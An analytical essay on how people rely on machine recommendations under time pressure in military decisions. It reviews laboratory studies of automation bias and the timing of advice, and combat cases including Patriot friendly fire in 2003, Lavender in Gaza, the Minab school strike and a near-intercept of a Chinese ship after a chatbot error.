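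People also took longest to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. Each explanation appeared one word at a time, and timing started only when all of it was on the screen, so the recorded times leave out much of the reading. The full delay for someone with a deadline would be longer.

Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results from attempts, such as explanations, to make people rely on AI more appropriately. These attempts helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

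These explanations support the machine's answer, which may be the problem. The Navy's evidence panel also listed the facts against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. Officers thought the panel would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, though mainly when the data conflicted and they had time to read the panel. Nobody has measured the effect of that panel alone. An earlier experiment by Marusich and others, published in 2024, offers some related support. People made better decisions when they saw the uncertainty of the machine's prediction as well as the prediction itself, and a captain can take in an uncertainty figure much faster than a paragraph.

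### Directing attention without giving an answer

An aid can also show a person where to look and leave the judgement to them. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) built such a display and tested it on 25 students, most of them from military training programmes. Each student commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, while three computer-controlled operators flew drones ahead to find enemy missiles. The student had to watch several large screens, and twice in each run the researchers called the student away to do something else.

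An eye tracker recorded where the student was looking. If something important happened and the student did not look at it within three seconds, the display showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box. If the student was already looking in the right place, nothing appeared, which avoided needless interruptions.

Each student did one run with the cues and one without. The researchers scored each run out of 100, based mainly on how much damage the convoy took and how long the mission lasted. Scores were significantly higher with the cues, but only the students who started without the cues clearly improved. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both runs.

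If practice alone had raised the scores, the students who had the cues first should have done better on their second run, without them, but they did not. Losing the cues may have cancelled out the benefit of practice, or the cues may help only people who already know the task. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a larger one that gave each person only one version would.

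The cues did not significantly change how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption. Oddly, 88% of the students said they had not noticed the cues. The researchers suggest that people can respond to signals without being aware of them, but a finding that depends on this needs to be replicated. A practical problem is that the eye tracker could not be calibrated properly for two of the students, even in a quiet laboratory.

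### The case for recommending an answer

Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to automate information gathering and analysis as much as they like, but to leave room for human judgement in the decision unless the aid is 100% reliable. This rule is too strict if the goal is to get the most decisions right, because people who decide from displayed information also make mistakes.

Suppose that people with a display are right a share *D* of the time. With a recommendation aid, they are right a share *R* of the time when its advice is right and *W* when it is wrong. If the aid is right a share *r* of the time, it beats the display on average when:

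r × R + (1 − r) × W > D

If, to use invented figures, *D* is 80%, *R* is 95% and *W* is 50%, the aid has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to beat the display. If it is right 80% of the time, people using it will be right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the display. But the targeting experiment suggests that *W* falls as an aid becomes more reliable. If *W* fell to 30%, people using this aid would be right only 82% of the time.

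The largest body of evidence on people working with AI also gives some support to recommendations. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall appeared in decision tasks rather than in creating content. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

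Those experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. AI is probably now more accurate than people in many more tasks, and in those tasks people lose accuracy when they overrule it without good reason. This is a serious argument against assuming that more human judgement is always safer.

Average accuracy is a weaker reason to follow an aid's recommendation when the decision is whether to fire. An average counts every mistake equally, but shooting down an airliner is far worse than warning one unnecessarily. Machine errors can also repeat across ships. Ten captains who misread a display will probably do so on different occasions, but if their ships all use the same aid, one flaw could give them all the same wrong answer on the same day. An enemy who found that flaw would have a reason to exploit it.

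Displays also take time to read. The Navy's evidence panel was most useful to officers who had time to read it, and in the targeting experiment only the recommendations clearly made people faster. A captain with ten seconds left may benefit more from one good recommendation than from a full account of the evidence.

The best design therefore depends partly on how many innocent explanations there could be for a detected object. Parasuraman and colleagues describe THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which automates much of the work of choosing an action but leaves people in control of carrying it out. An object that appears to be a ballistic missile falling towards a city leaves little time to respond and is rarely something else. An unidentified aircraft near an airline route could be many things, and a captain who sees only the label "hostile" cannot tell which.

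An aid can also do both, by showing information first and recommending an answer later. *Beyond Recommendations* describes an aid that helps pilots evaluate the airports around them throughout the flight, so that they have already been doing this when it recommends one. In a study with 32 professional pilots, this continuous support led to faster decisions when it was combined with recommendations. The pilots already knew much of what they needed to judge the recommendation when it appeared. An air defence display could likewise help operators evaluate an aircraft while it is still far away, but this would not help with one that first appears at close range.

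## Accepting or checking a machine's advice under a deadline

When a recommendation appears with only seconds left, an officer can accept it, reject it or use the remaining time to check it. A deadline might lead people to accept the machine's answer because it saves work, or to ignore it because reading it is one more thing to do.

### Whether people in a hurry use the machine more

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment at MIT in which 16 people, mostly students, planned missile strikes on a computer. They had to match Tomahawk cruise missiles to a larger number of missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment, and a good plan also covered the most important missions with the missiles most likely to hit. Participants could do the matching by hand or ask for an automatic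 plan, which always used suitable missiles but was usually not the best possible.

All 16 participants did two five-minute scenarios. In one of them, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of using the automation more were twice as high in that scenario. Scores did not differ significantly between the two scenarios, perhaps because the automation made up for the lost time, or because the sample was too small to reveal a difference.

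The experiment has a flaw, because the new orders gave participants a second problem to solve as well as less time. Someone who asked for one automatic plan per problem would have used the automation more in that scenario even if they didn't feel hurried. A cleaner test would have reversed the priorities in both scenarios and allowed more time in one.

Several participants told the researchers afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others said they had refused to use it from the start because they thought they could do better by hand, and the researchers had the impression that the new orders hurt these people most. The participant with the best score under pressure accepted the automatic plan as good enough and then improved one part of it.

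In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid that gave its own diagnosis. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

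Time pressure may improve people's decisions when they have a highly reliable automated aid. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, report that people with enough time tended to ignore such an aid and did worse than it would have done alone. People in a hurry tended to follow its advice and did as well as the aid or better. The benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find, probably because people needed less help with those.

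A very accurate aid is hard to improve on. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, a follow-up with 72 students, the aid was right 95% of the time. Someone who overrules such an aid in one case in ten can at best match its accuracy, because even if those cases include all of its mistakes, half of the overruled answers will have been right.

Time pressure also seems to make people worse at telling good advice from bad. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which people had 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. Time pressure affected performance with or without an aid, and people with the aid agreed with many of its wrong recommendations. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of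 time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft), people had to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Those with 12 seconds to decide caught fewer of the aid's mistakes than those with 25.

People under time pressure may rely more on a machine's advice without feeling less confident. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a pathology experiment that compared 280 AI-assisted estimates made under time pressure with 280 made without it. Under time pressure, average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. The rise in reliance is small and could be due to chance.

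Skipping a check can be reasonable. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) point out that people may check advice less as a way of managing their workload. An operator with five urgent problems may be right to accept advice on four of them and think about the fifth.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

A designer can also choose when the advice appears. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested two timings with 316 people, who spent 20 minutes prescribing medicine to imaginary sick aliens, using each alien's symptoms and a set of rules. One group saw the AI's recommendation, with a short explanation, before answering. A second group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth had a random mix of all three arrangements.

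About half the participants also saw two clocks, one counting down the whole session and the other allowing 60 seconds per alien. They could go over the 60 seconds, but the numbers turned red when they did. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers gave half marks for the less effective medicine, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.70 out of 1.

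| | Average score | Time per alien | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clocks: no AI | 0.66 | 86 seconds | – |
| No clocks: advice first | 0.77 | 76 seconds | 41% |
| No clocks: own answer first | 0.79 | 79 seconds | 36% |
| Clocks: no AI | 0.51 | 44 seconds | – |
| Clocks: advice first | 0.74 | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Clocks: own answer first | 0.76 | 55 seconds | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the machine's advice first were 14 seconds faster than people who gave their own answer first, and their scores were about the same. They also followed more of the poor advice, but this lowered their scores less than it might have, partly because some of the poor advice still earned half marks. Without time pressure, the order made no significant difference to speed.

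The better order depends on the job. At these average speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn roughly 22 points, while someone who answered first would treat about 22 aliens and earn roughly 17 points. The faster person would also lose about 7.6 points to mistakes, compared with 5.2 for the slower one. Showing the advice first therefore suits a hospital with a long queue. A captain who has one aircraft to judge and a minute to spare gains nothing from being 14 seconds faster, and should prefer the order that makes bad advice easier to catch.

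Accepting every recommendation would have taken almost no time and scored 0.70. Under pressure, 41 seconds of thought raised the score to 0.74, and 55 seconds raised it to 0.76. This suggests that people's own work made a real improvement, but a crew with 20 other decisions waiting might reasonably spend the time on those.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. In that experiment, the clocks did not significantly increase over-reliance on advice shown first. Once people had worked against the clocks, they kept much the same pace in blocks without them. A crew that trains only at full speed may likewise keep skipping checks when it has time to make them.

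In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered questions about spatial reasoning or estimated how many objects they saw, then received a suggestion from an AI and gave a final answer. People with more time for the final answer were more likely to follow the AI, which seems to contradict the idea that time pressure increases reliance on AI.

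Both findings can hold because people tend to stay close to the first answer they have, and moving away from it takes time. Psychologists call this anchoring, and the drift-diffusion model can represent it as a starting point closer to the first answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses anchoring to reconcile Cao and colleagues' result with that of *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and others, 2020). In the 2020 study, people saw the AI's prediction at the start and moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the anchor was the person's own answer.

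A deadline therefore makes people more likely to accept wrong advice if they see the machine's answer before forming their own. If they form their own answer first, it makes them more likely to reject advice that would have corrected them.

This explanation does not fit every result. Anchoring predicts that people who answer first will follow less of the poor advice under time pressure, but those in the alien experiment followed slightly more. The time limits had also rushed their first answers, and people may give up a rushed answer more easily. The measure also counts anyone who had independently chosen the same poor medicine as the AI. To predict a deadline's effect, a designer needs to know which part of the decision it will shorten.

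### Clinicians, officers and pilots

The participants in these experiments on when to show advice were not experts at their tasks. Mastrianni and colleagues, by contrast, tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six healthcare organisations. Each worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children and had limited time to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support in some cases, a display summarising the patient's information in others, and the same display plus a recommendation in the rest.

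Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the display and recommendation than with no support, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The display alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but it also did not differ significantly from the display with the recommendation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the combination helped but weak evidence that the recommendation was the reason. Neither kind of support made clinicians slower.

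The advice may have taken no extra time because it came at the end of each case. The display filled in as the case unfolded, and many clinicians had already formed a view by the time the recommendation appeared, so they could use it to check their own thinking. Some liked this, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance or might bias them. In a real emergency it would be harder to know when to show a recommendation, because information about the patient arrives unpredictably.

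Salatino and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with military participants, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. They played drone operators who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Attacking was clearly right in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the hardest ones, an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops.

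Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where attacking was clearly right, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of the hard ones. The type of scenario is the only factor that Salatino and colleagues report as affecting how often participants attacked. Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had advice from an AI, giving an average rating of 69 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75 without it. The average was also slightly lower when they had 4 seconds rather than 15 (71 against 73).

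Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as evidence that time pressure leads to over-reliance. That goes further than their results, which do not include how often participants followed wrong advice. People who feel less responsible might check less carefully, but they might also just be accurately reporting that something else contributed to the decision.

A US Army laboratory tested experienced operators under heavy workloads, which are similar to time pressure but not the same. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 active-duty military aviators four simulated flying tasks to do at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to switch on the automation when their workload was higher. Their answers to trust questionnaires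 did not predict how much they used it. Organisations that want to know how busy crews will use an aid should therefore watch them use it, because asking whether they trust it may reveal little.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether people check advice more carefully when lives are at stake. The 52 participants looked at invented X-rays of cartoon-like creatures and decided which had a bone disease. An AI advised them and was right in 28 of 40 cases. Johnson told some participants that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if they did poorly, and told the others that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50.

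People in the high-stakes group took longer with the AI's advice, but they were no more accurate and they followed more of its wrong advice. Johnson also looked at cases where the AI was wrong and the participant had been right without it. When the stakes were low, people who spent longer on these cases were more likely to keep their own answer, but the paper's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference when the stakes were high.

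The participants chose how long to spend, so they may have spent longest on the cases that confused them most. The result still suggests that more time may not be enough for anxious people to catch a machine's mistakes. They also need a way to check whether the machine is right, such as a second sensor or a clear test that its answer has to pass.

### How many recommendations a team can check

An aid that produces recommendations quickly can overwhelm the people who are supposed to check them. The following numbers are an invented illustration. Suppose that an aid makes 200 recommendations and that 10% of them are wrong, which makes 20 errors. Four reviewers have an hour each, and a check takes six minutes, so they can examine 40 recommendations. If they choose those 40 at random and a check catches 80% of the errors it is used on, then:

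errors caught = checks × share of recommendations that are wrong × share of errors a check catches

This gives 40 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 3.2, so about 17 of the 20 errors get through.

Now suppose the developers halve the error rate to 5%, and the headquarters responds by asking for 400 recommendations. There are still 20 errors, but each check is half as likely to find one. The reviewers catch 1.6 errors on average, so about 18 reach the people who act on the advice, slightly more than before the aid improved.

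The table varies the assumptions one or two at a time, starting from the original 200 recommendations.

| Change | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Half the error rate, twice the volume | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| Half the error rate, same volume | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| A check catches every error | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| A check takes three minutes and still catches 80% | 6.4 | 13.6 |
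| A check takes three minutes but catches only 40% | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| The reviewers check the 40 most doubtful cases, which contain half the errors | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| The 40 most doubtful cases contain 80% of the errors | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| The 40 most doubtful cases contain only one error | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| Twenty reviewers check everything | 16.0 | 4.0 |

Making each check more thorough barely helps here, because the reviewers never see most of the errors. Choosing the right cases to check helps much more, if someone can tell which are doubtful. An aid working from an out-of-date map may give high confidence ratings to the recommendations that are wrong, and checking its low-confidence recommendations would then catch fewer errors than checking at random.

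Reviewers can protect themselves against this by also checking some of the confident recommendations. Suppose that the 40 most doubtful cases contain ten of the errors, spread evenly among them. If the reviewers check 30 of these cases and ten recommendations picked at random from the rest, they will catch about 6.6 errors instead of 8, but they may discover that the aid is making mistakes it does not flag.

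Reviewers will also reject some correct recommendations. In the original case, 36 of the 40 they examine are right. If they wrongly reject 10% of those, they lose 3.6 good recommendations while stopping 3.2 bad ones. If they check the doubtful cases instead, they lose 3 good ones and stop 8 bad ones. Whether either exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The illustration favors the reviewers by assuming that they work as well at the end of the hour as at the beginning, and that recommendations can wait. The last recommendation each reviewer checks waits 54 minutes before the check starts. That delay may be acceptable if the target is a bridge, but a missile launcher could have moved by then.

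People are also limited in how much they can supervise at once. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an experiment in which operators supervised simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. The operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the tempo was low or high. They gave only high-level instructions, so automating the detailed work did not remove the limit.

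### What the remedies cost in time

Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance. In the alien experiment, it cut the share of poor advice that hurried people followed from 59% to 44%, but each decision took about a third longer. Some people may benefit much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they followed poor advice. On hard questions under time pressure, those who followed it more often scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first.

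This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds, an aid could delay its advice only for the people who need slowing down. Participants who followed a lot of poor advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, so an aid might be able to identify them after brief use.

Making a judgement before seeing the advice can also reduce accuracy when the AI is good. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, the advice appeared only if it contradicted the person's first answer. People were less likely to follow advice shown this way, and they rejected right advice as well as wrong. Overall, they did no better than people who saw the advice from the start. When there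 are only two possible answers, an AI that is more accurate than the person will be right in most of their disagreements, so people who stick to their own answers will usually be wrong.

Nobody in that experiment faced a deadline. Under a very short one, there may not be time for two separate judgements. Cummings and colleagues report that the Patriot air defence system, in automatic mode, gives operators about 15 seconds to veto a decision. The emergency clinicians suggest letting people form a view while the information is still coming in and showing them the recommendation at the end. This adds little or no time, but it requires operators to see the raw information early enough.

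Showing the machine's confidence takes less time. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, people could ask for the AI's rating of how similar the two faces were. Those who asked for it followed the AI's advice less, but the ratings helped no more overall than plain advice. One reason may be that people can't work out from a similarity of 60% how likely the AI is to be right.

A statement such as "right in seven out of ten cases like this" would be more useful to a captain. The figure would have to come from tests in similar conditions, because a number that was accurate in peacetime may be badly wrong when an enemy is jamming the radar. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes a related idea, a message that tells people to take their time and check the display when their trust in the aid is inappropriate. Such a message depends on knowing how reliable the aid is at that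 moment, which a crew in combat may find out only much later. The crew also may not have time to check the display.

Triage means spending more of the available time on some cases than on others. *Deciding Fast and Slow* treats time as a resource for moving people away from a wrong answer, and its second experiment tests a strategy for allocating that time. Triage need not add any time overall: a crew with five minutes for ten recommendations could spend 30 seconds on each, or 15 seconds on seven of them and 65 seconds on the other three. But the cases must be sorted first, and if the aid sorts them, the crew depends on it for both the answers and the warning that an answer may be wrong.

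It would make sense to decide which recommendations to check by the consequences of a mistake as well as by how doubtful they are. A recommendation that is 95% likely to be right may still deserve a check if a mistake would kill civilians, while a doubtful one about which road a supply truck should take may not. The possible consequences are often clear before an operation begins, so sorting recommendations by them takes less time during it.

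The last remedy is to agree on rules in advance, before there is a deadline. A staff could decide which kinds of recommendation to accept without a check, which always need one, and what happens if time runs out. None of these experiments tested such rules directly, but the MIT participants who thought of the automation too late would probably have benefited from a rule to use it whenever their orders changed. The captain of the Aegis cruiser used a similar method when setting a minimum distance for the Iranian jets.

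A sensible rule would let people accept advice without checking it only if the aid is more accurate on that kind of case than people are in the time available, and its mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse. In the alien experiment, hurried people without an AI scored 0.51 and the AI alone would have scored 0.70, so the first condition was clearly met. Such rules can fail when a case only looks routine, perhaps because an enemy has learned the rules and disguised an attack.

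The rule for when time runs out may matter most, because it applies to every recommendation that nobody has checked. In the illustration, the four reviewers leave 160 of the 200 recommendations unchecked, of which about 144 are right and 16 are wrong. Accepting all of these lets through the 16 errors, while discarding them loses the 144 good recommendations. For supply routes, accepting them is probably better. For air strikes in a city, a commander may decide that losing most of the targets is better than carrying out 16 mistaken strikes.

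## What happened when machine advice was used in combat

Machine mistakes are harder to study in combat than in experiments, where researchers choose when the machine will be wrong and count how many people notice. A mistake in combat usually becomes public only if it kills someone or nearly does, and most of the people who know how it happened are not allowed to discuss it. Enough is known about four cases to compare them with the experiments.

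### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and labels them as aircraft or types of missile. In its automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

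In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. As the jet descended, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

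The inquiry found several causes. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

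Waiting would have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile. The crew's only check was also weak, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would reply.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. The board blamed the friendly-fire losses on unreliable identification equipment, poor data sharing between units, and largely automatic operation in which crews learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

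John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent decades working on Patriot for the US Army, puts more weight on training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that crews practised routine drills but needed practice at making difficult judgements, and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became expert. He thinks supervising an automated system takes more skill than the Army assumed, because the operator has to know when the system is likely to be wrong.

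Hawley's argument fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, since crews cannot learn to recognise false alarms from drills that contain none. But in the Tornado case even a very skilled crew would have had little evidence to judge by, with one minute to decide, no reply from the aircraft and no information from other units. Narrower criteria and a working data link would probably have helped more than greater skill.

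### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at its peak had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), the officers' main complaint was that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, although it was wrong up to 10% of the time.

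One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The check was fast because it looked for only one kind of mistake. It might catch a militant's wife using his phone, but a male civilian whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass. If the 10% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and most of the men among them would have passed the check.

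The officers told *+972* that their superiors kept pressing them for more targets, but they had no deadline set by an incoming missile. At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. If a hundred officers had divided the names and spent an hour on each, they would have finished in about 46 eight-hour days. Commanders may have believed that a delay of weeks would let militants kill more Israelis, which would make the time pressure real, but they had far more choice about how much time to allow than the Patriot crews did.

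The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that scores people can serve as a recommendation aid whatever its owners call it. The more serious disagreement is about how carefully people checked. The six officers were anonymous, but they described their own side's conduct, and their accounts agreed. Those accounts are good evidence that some reviews were cursory and weaker evidence of how many were. Records of how long analysts spent on each name could settle the question, but outsiders cannot see them.

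### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program for planning strikes. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it can suggest targets, help staff rank them and recommend munitions. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

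The United States used Maven when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by the United States in the first 38 days.

On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the strike at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing began. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times analysis of satellite data, which found that the school had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. In the American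 targeting data, the building was still part of the base.

Published death tolls range from about 155 to more than 175. The higher figures mostly come from the first weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer gave at least 175 on 11 March, ProPublica cited Iranian health officials for a toll above 165, and GZERO Media reported at least 168. In July, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gave at least 157 dead, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. In late November, O'Connor gave 156, including 120 children. Hudson notes that Iranian authorities have given figures across almost this whole range. The later counts are probably more accurate, because officials often correct their first figures and the later ones include a breakdown. Some accounts mention only the 120 children, which can be mistaken for the full death toll.

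American staff had several chances to notice the error. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say the base was probably on a target list built by the US over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But people who did not compare new satellite images with old ones had little reason to doubt the list.

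The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that at least one analyst flagged the change in 2019, using a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. American doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, to check that the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is unclear whether anyone took that step for Minab.

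Albergotti's sources blame people for the deaths, and Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. This is a strong case against the claim that a chatbot picked out a school to bomb. But an AI given the same old database would have repeated the mistake unless someone had also connected it to newer images, the analyst's note or the internet, and told it to look for contradictions.

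Maven may also have affected the strike without choosing the target, for example by moving the target up the list or preparing it for attack sooner. O'Connor describes press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Of these, outdated intelligence has the most public evidence. Outsiders would need to know what Maven showed the staff, and what the staff did with it, to judge whether they relied too much on AI.

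The companies' statements do not answer that. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Journalists also disagree about Claude's part in the wider campaign. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as a tool for summarising documents. Forecast International disputes one published account of Claude's role.

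Palantir has since changed Maven. According to a September Bloomberg report that Keating cites, the upgrades are meant to make the system recheck its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. That addresses the right problem, but the second review could confirm the same mistake unless it uses a source other than the old database.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the document had been nearly finished for months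 and that officials were holding it back until after the 3 November elections.

### Why 1,000 targets a day does not mean 86 seconds each

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in 24 hours works out at one every 86 seconds. This is the rate at which the attackers hit targets, and it equals the time people spent reviewing each one only if a single team reviewed them all, one after another, on the day of the strikes. In general:

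average review time = number of teams × time available ÷ number of targets

The table applies this to 1,000 targets, with invented numbers of teams working around the clock in shifts.

| Teams working in parallel | All review on the day of the strikes | All review in the 48 hours before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 2.4 hours |

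The real number of teams is not public. The table also leaves out that many of the targets were fixed sites that analysts had studied for years. So the pace of the strikes does not prove that the reviews were hasty.

It doesn't prove that they were careful, either, because an average can hide large differences. A mobile missile launcher that appears during the battle may get a few minutes, while a bridge has had years. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets.

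The error about the Minab school survived years of review. More time per target would have helped only if reviewers had used it to examine evidence that was missing from the database. A review that relies on the database alone catches almost none of the errors in it, however long the review takes.

### The Chinese ship

The fourth case nearly ended in violence. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

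The report was wrong. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that an analyst had used an AI chatbot, which misidentified the material on board. Officials discovered the error and called off the operation. Keating adds that military planes were already in the air by then, and that one of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war".

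Nobody has said publicly what the analyst asked the chatbot, what documents it worked from, whether the analyst checked its answer, or who discovered the error and how. In *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, Mehta says only that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation. How much time they had is also unknown, although the ship's movement would have limited it. The whole account comes from four anonymous sources, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment.

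Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but there is no public evidence that the analyst accepted the answer because it came from a machine.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford University and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources are. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. This could matter more as a report is passed on, because the analyst at least knew that a chatbot was involved, while a commander who received the finished report may have seen only an ordinary intelligence assessment. If so, even an officer well trained to question AI would not have known that the report contained any AI output.

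In the ship's case, unlike at Minab, someone compared the claim with better information, or at least found a reason to doubt it, while there was still time to stop. Learning how they did it would probably help other staffs more than another account of the original mistake.

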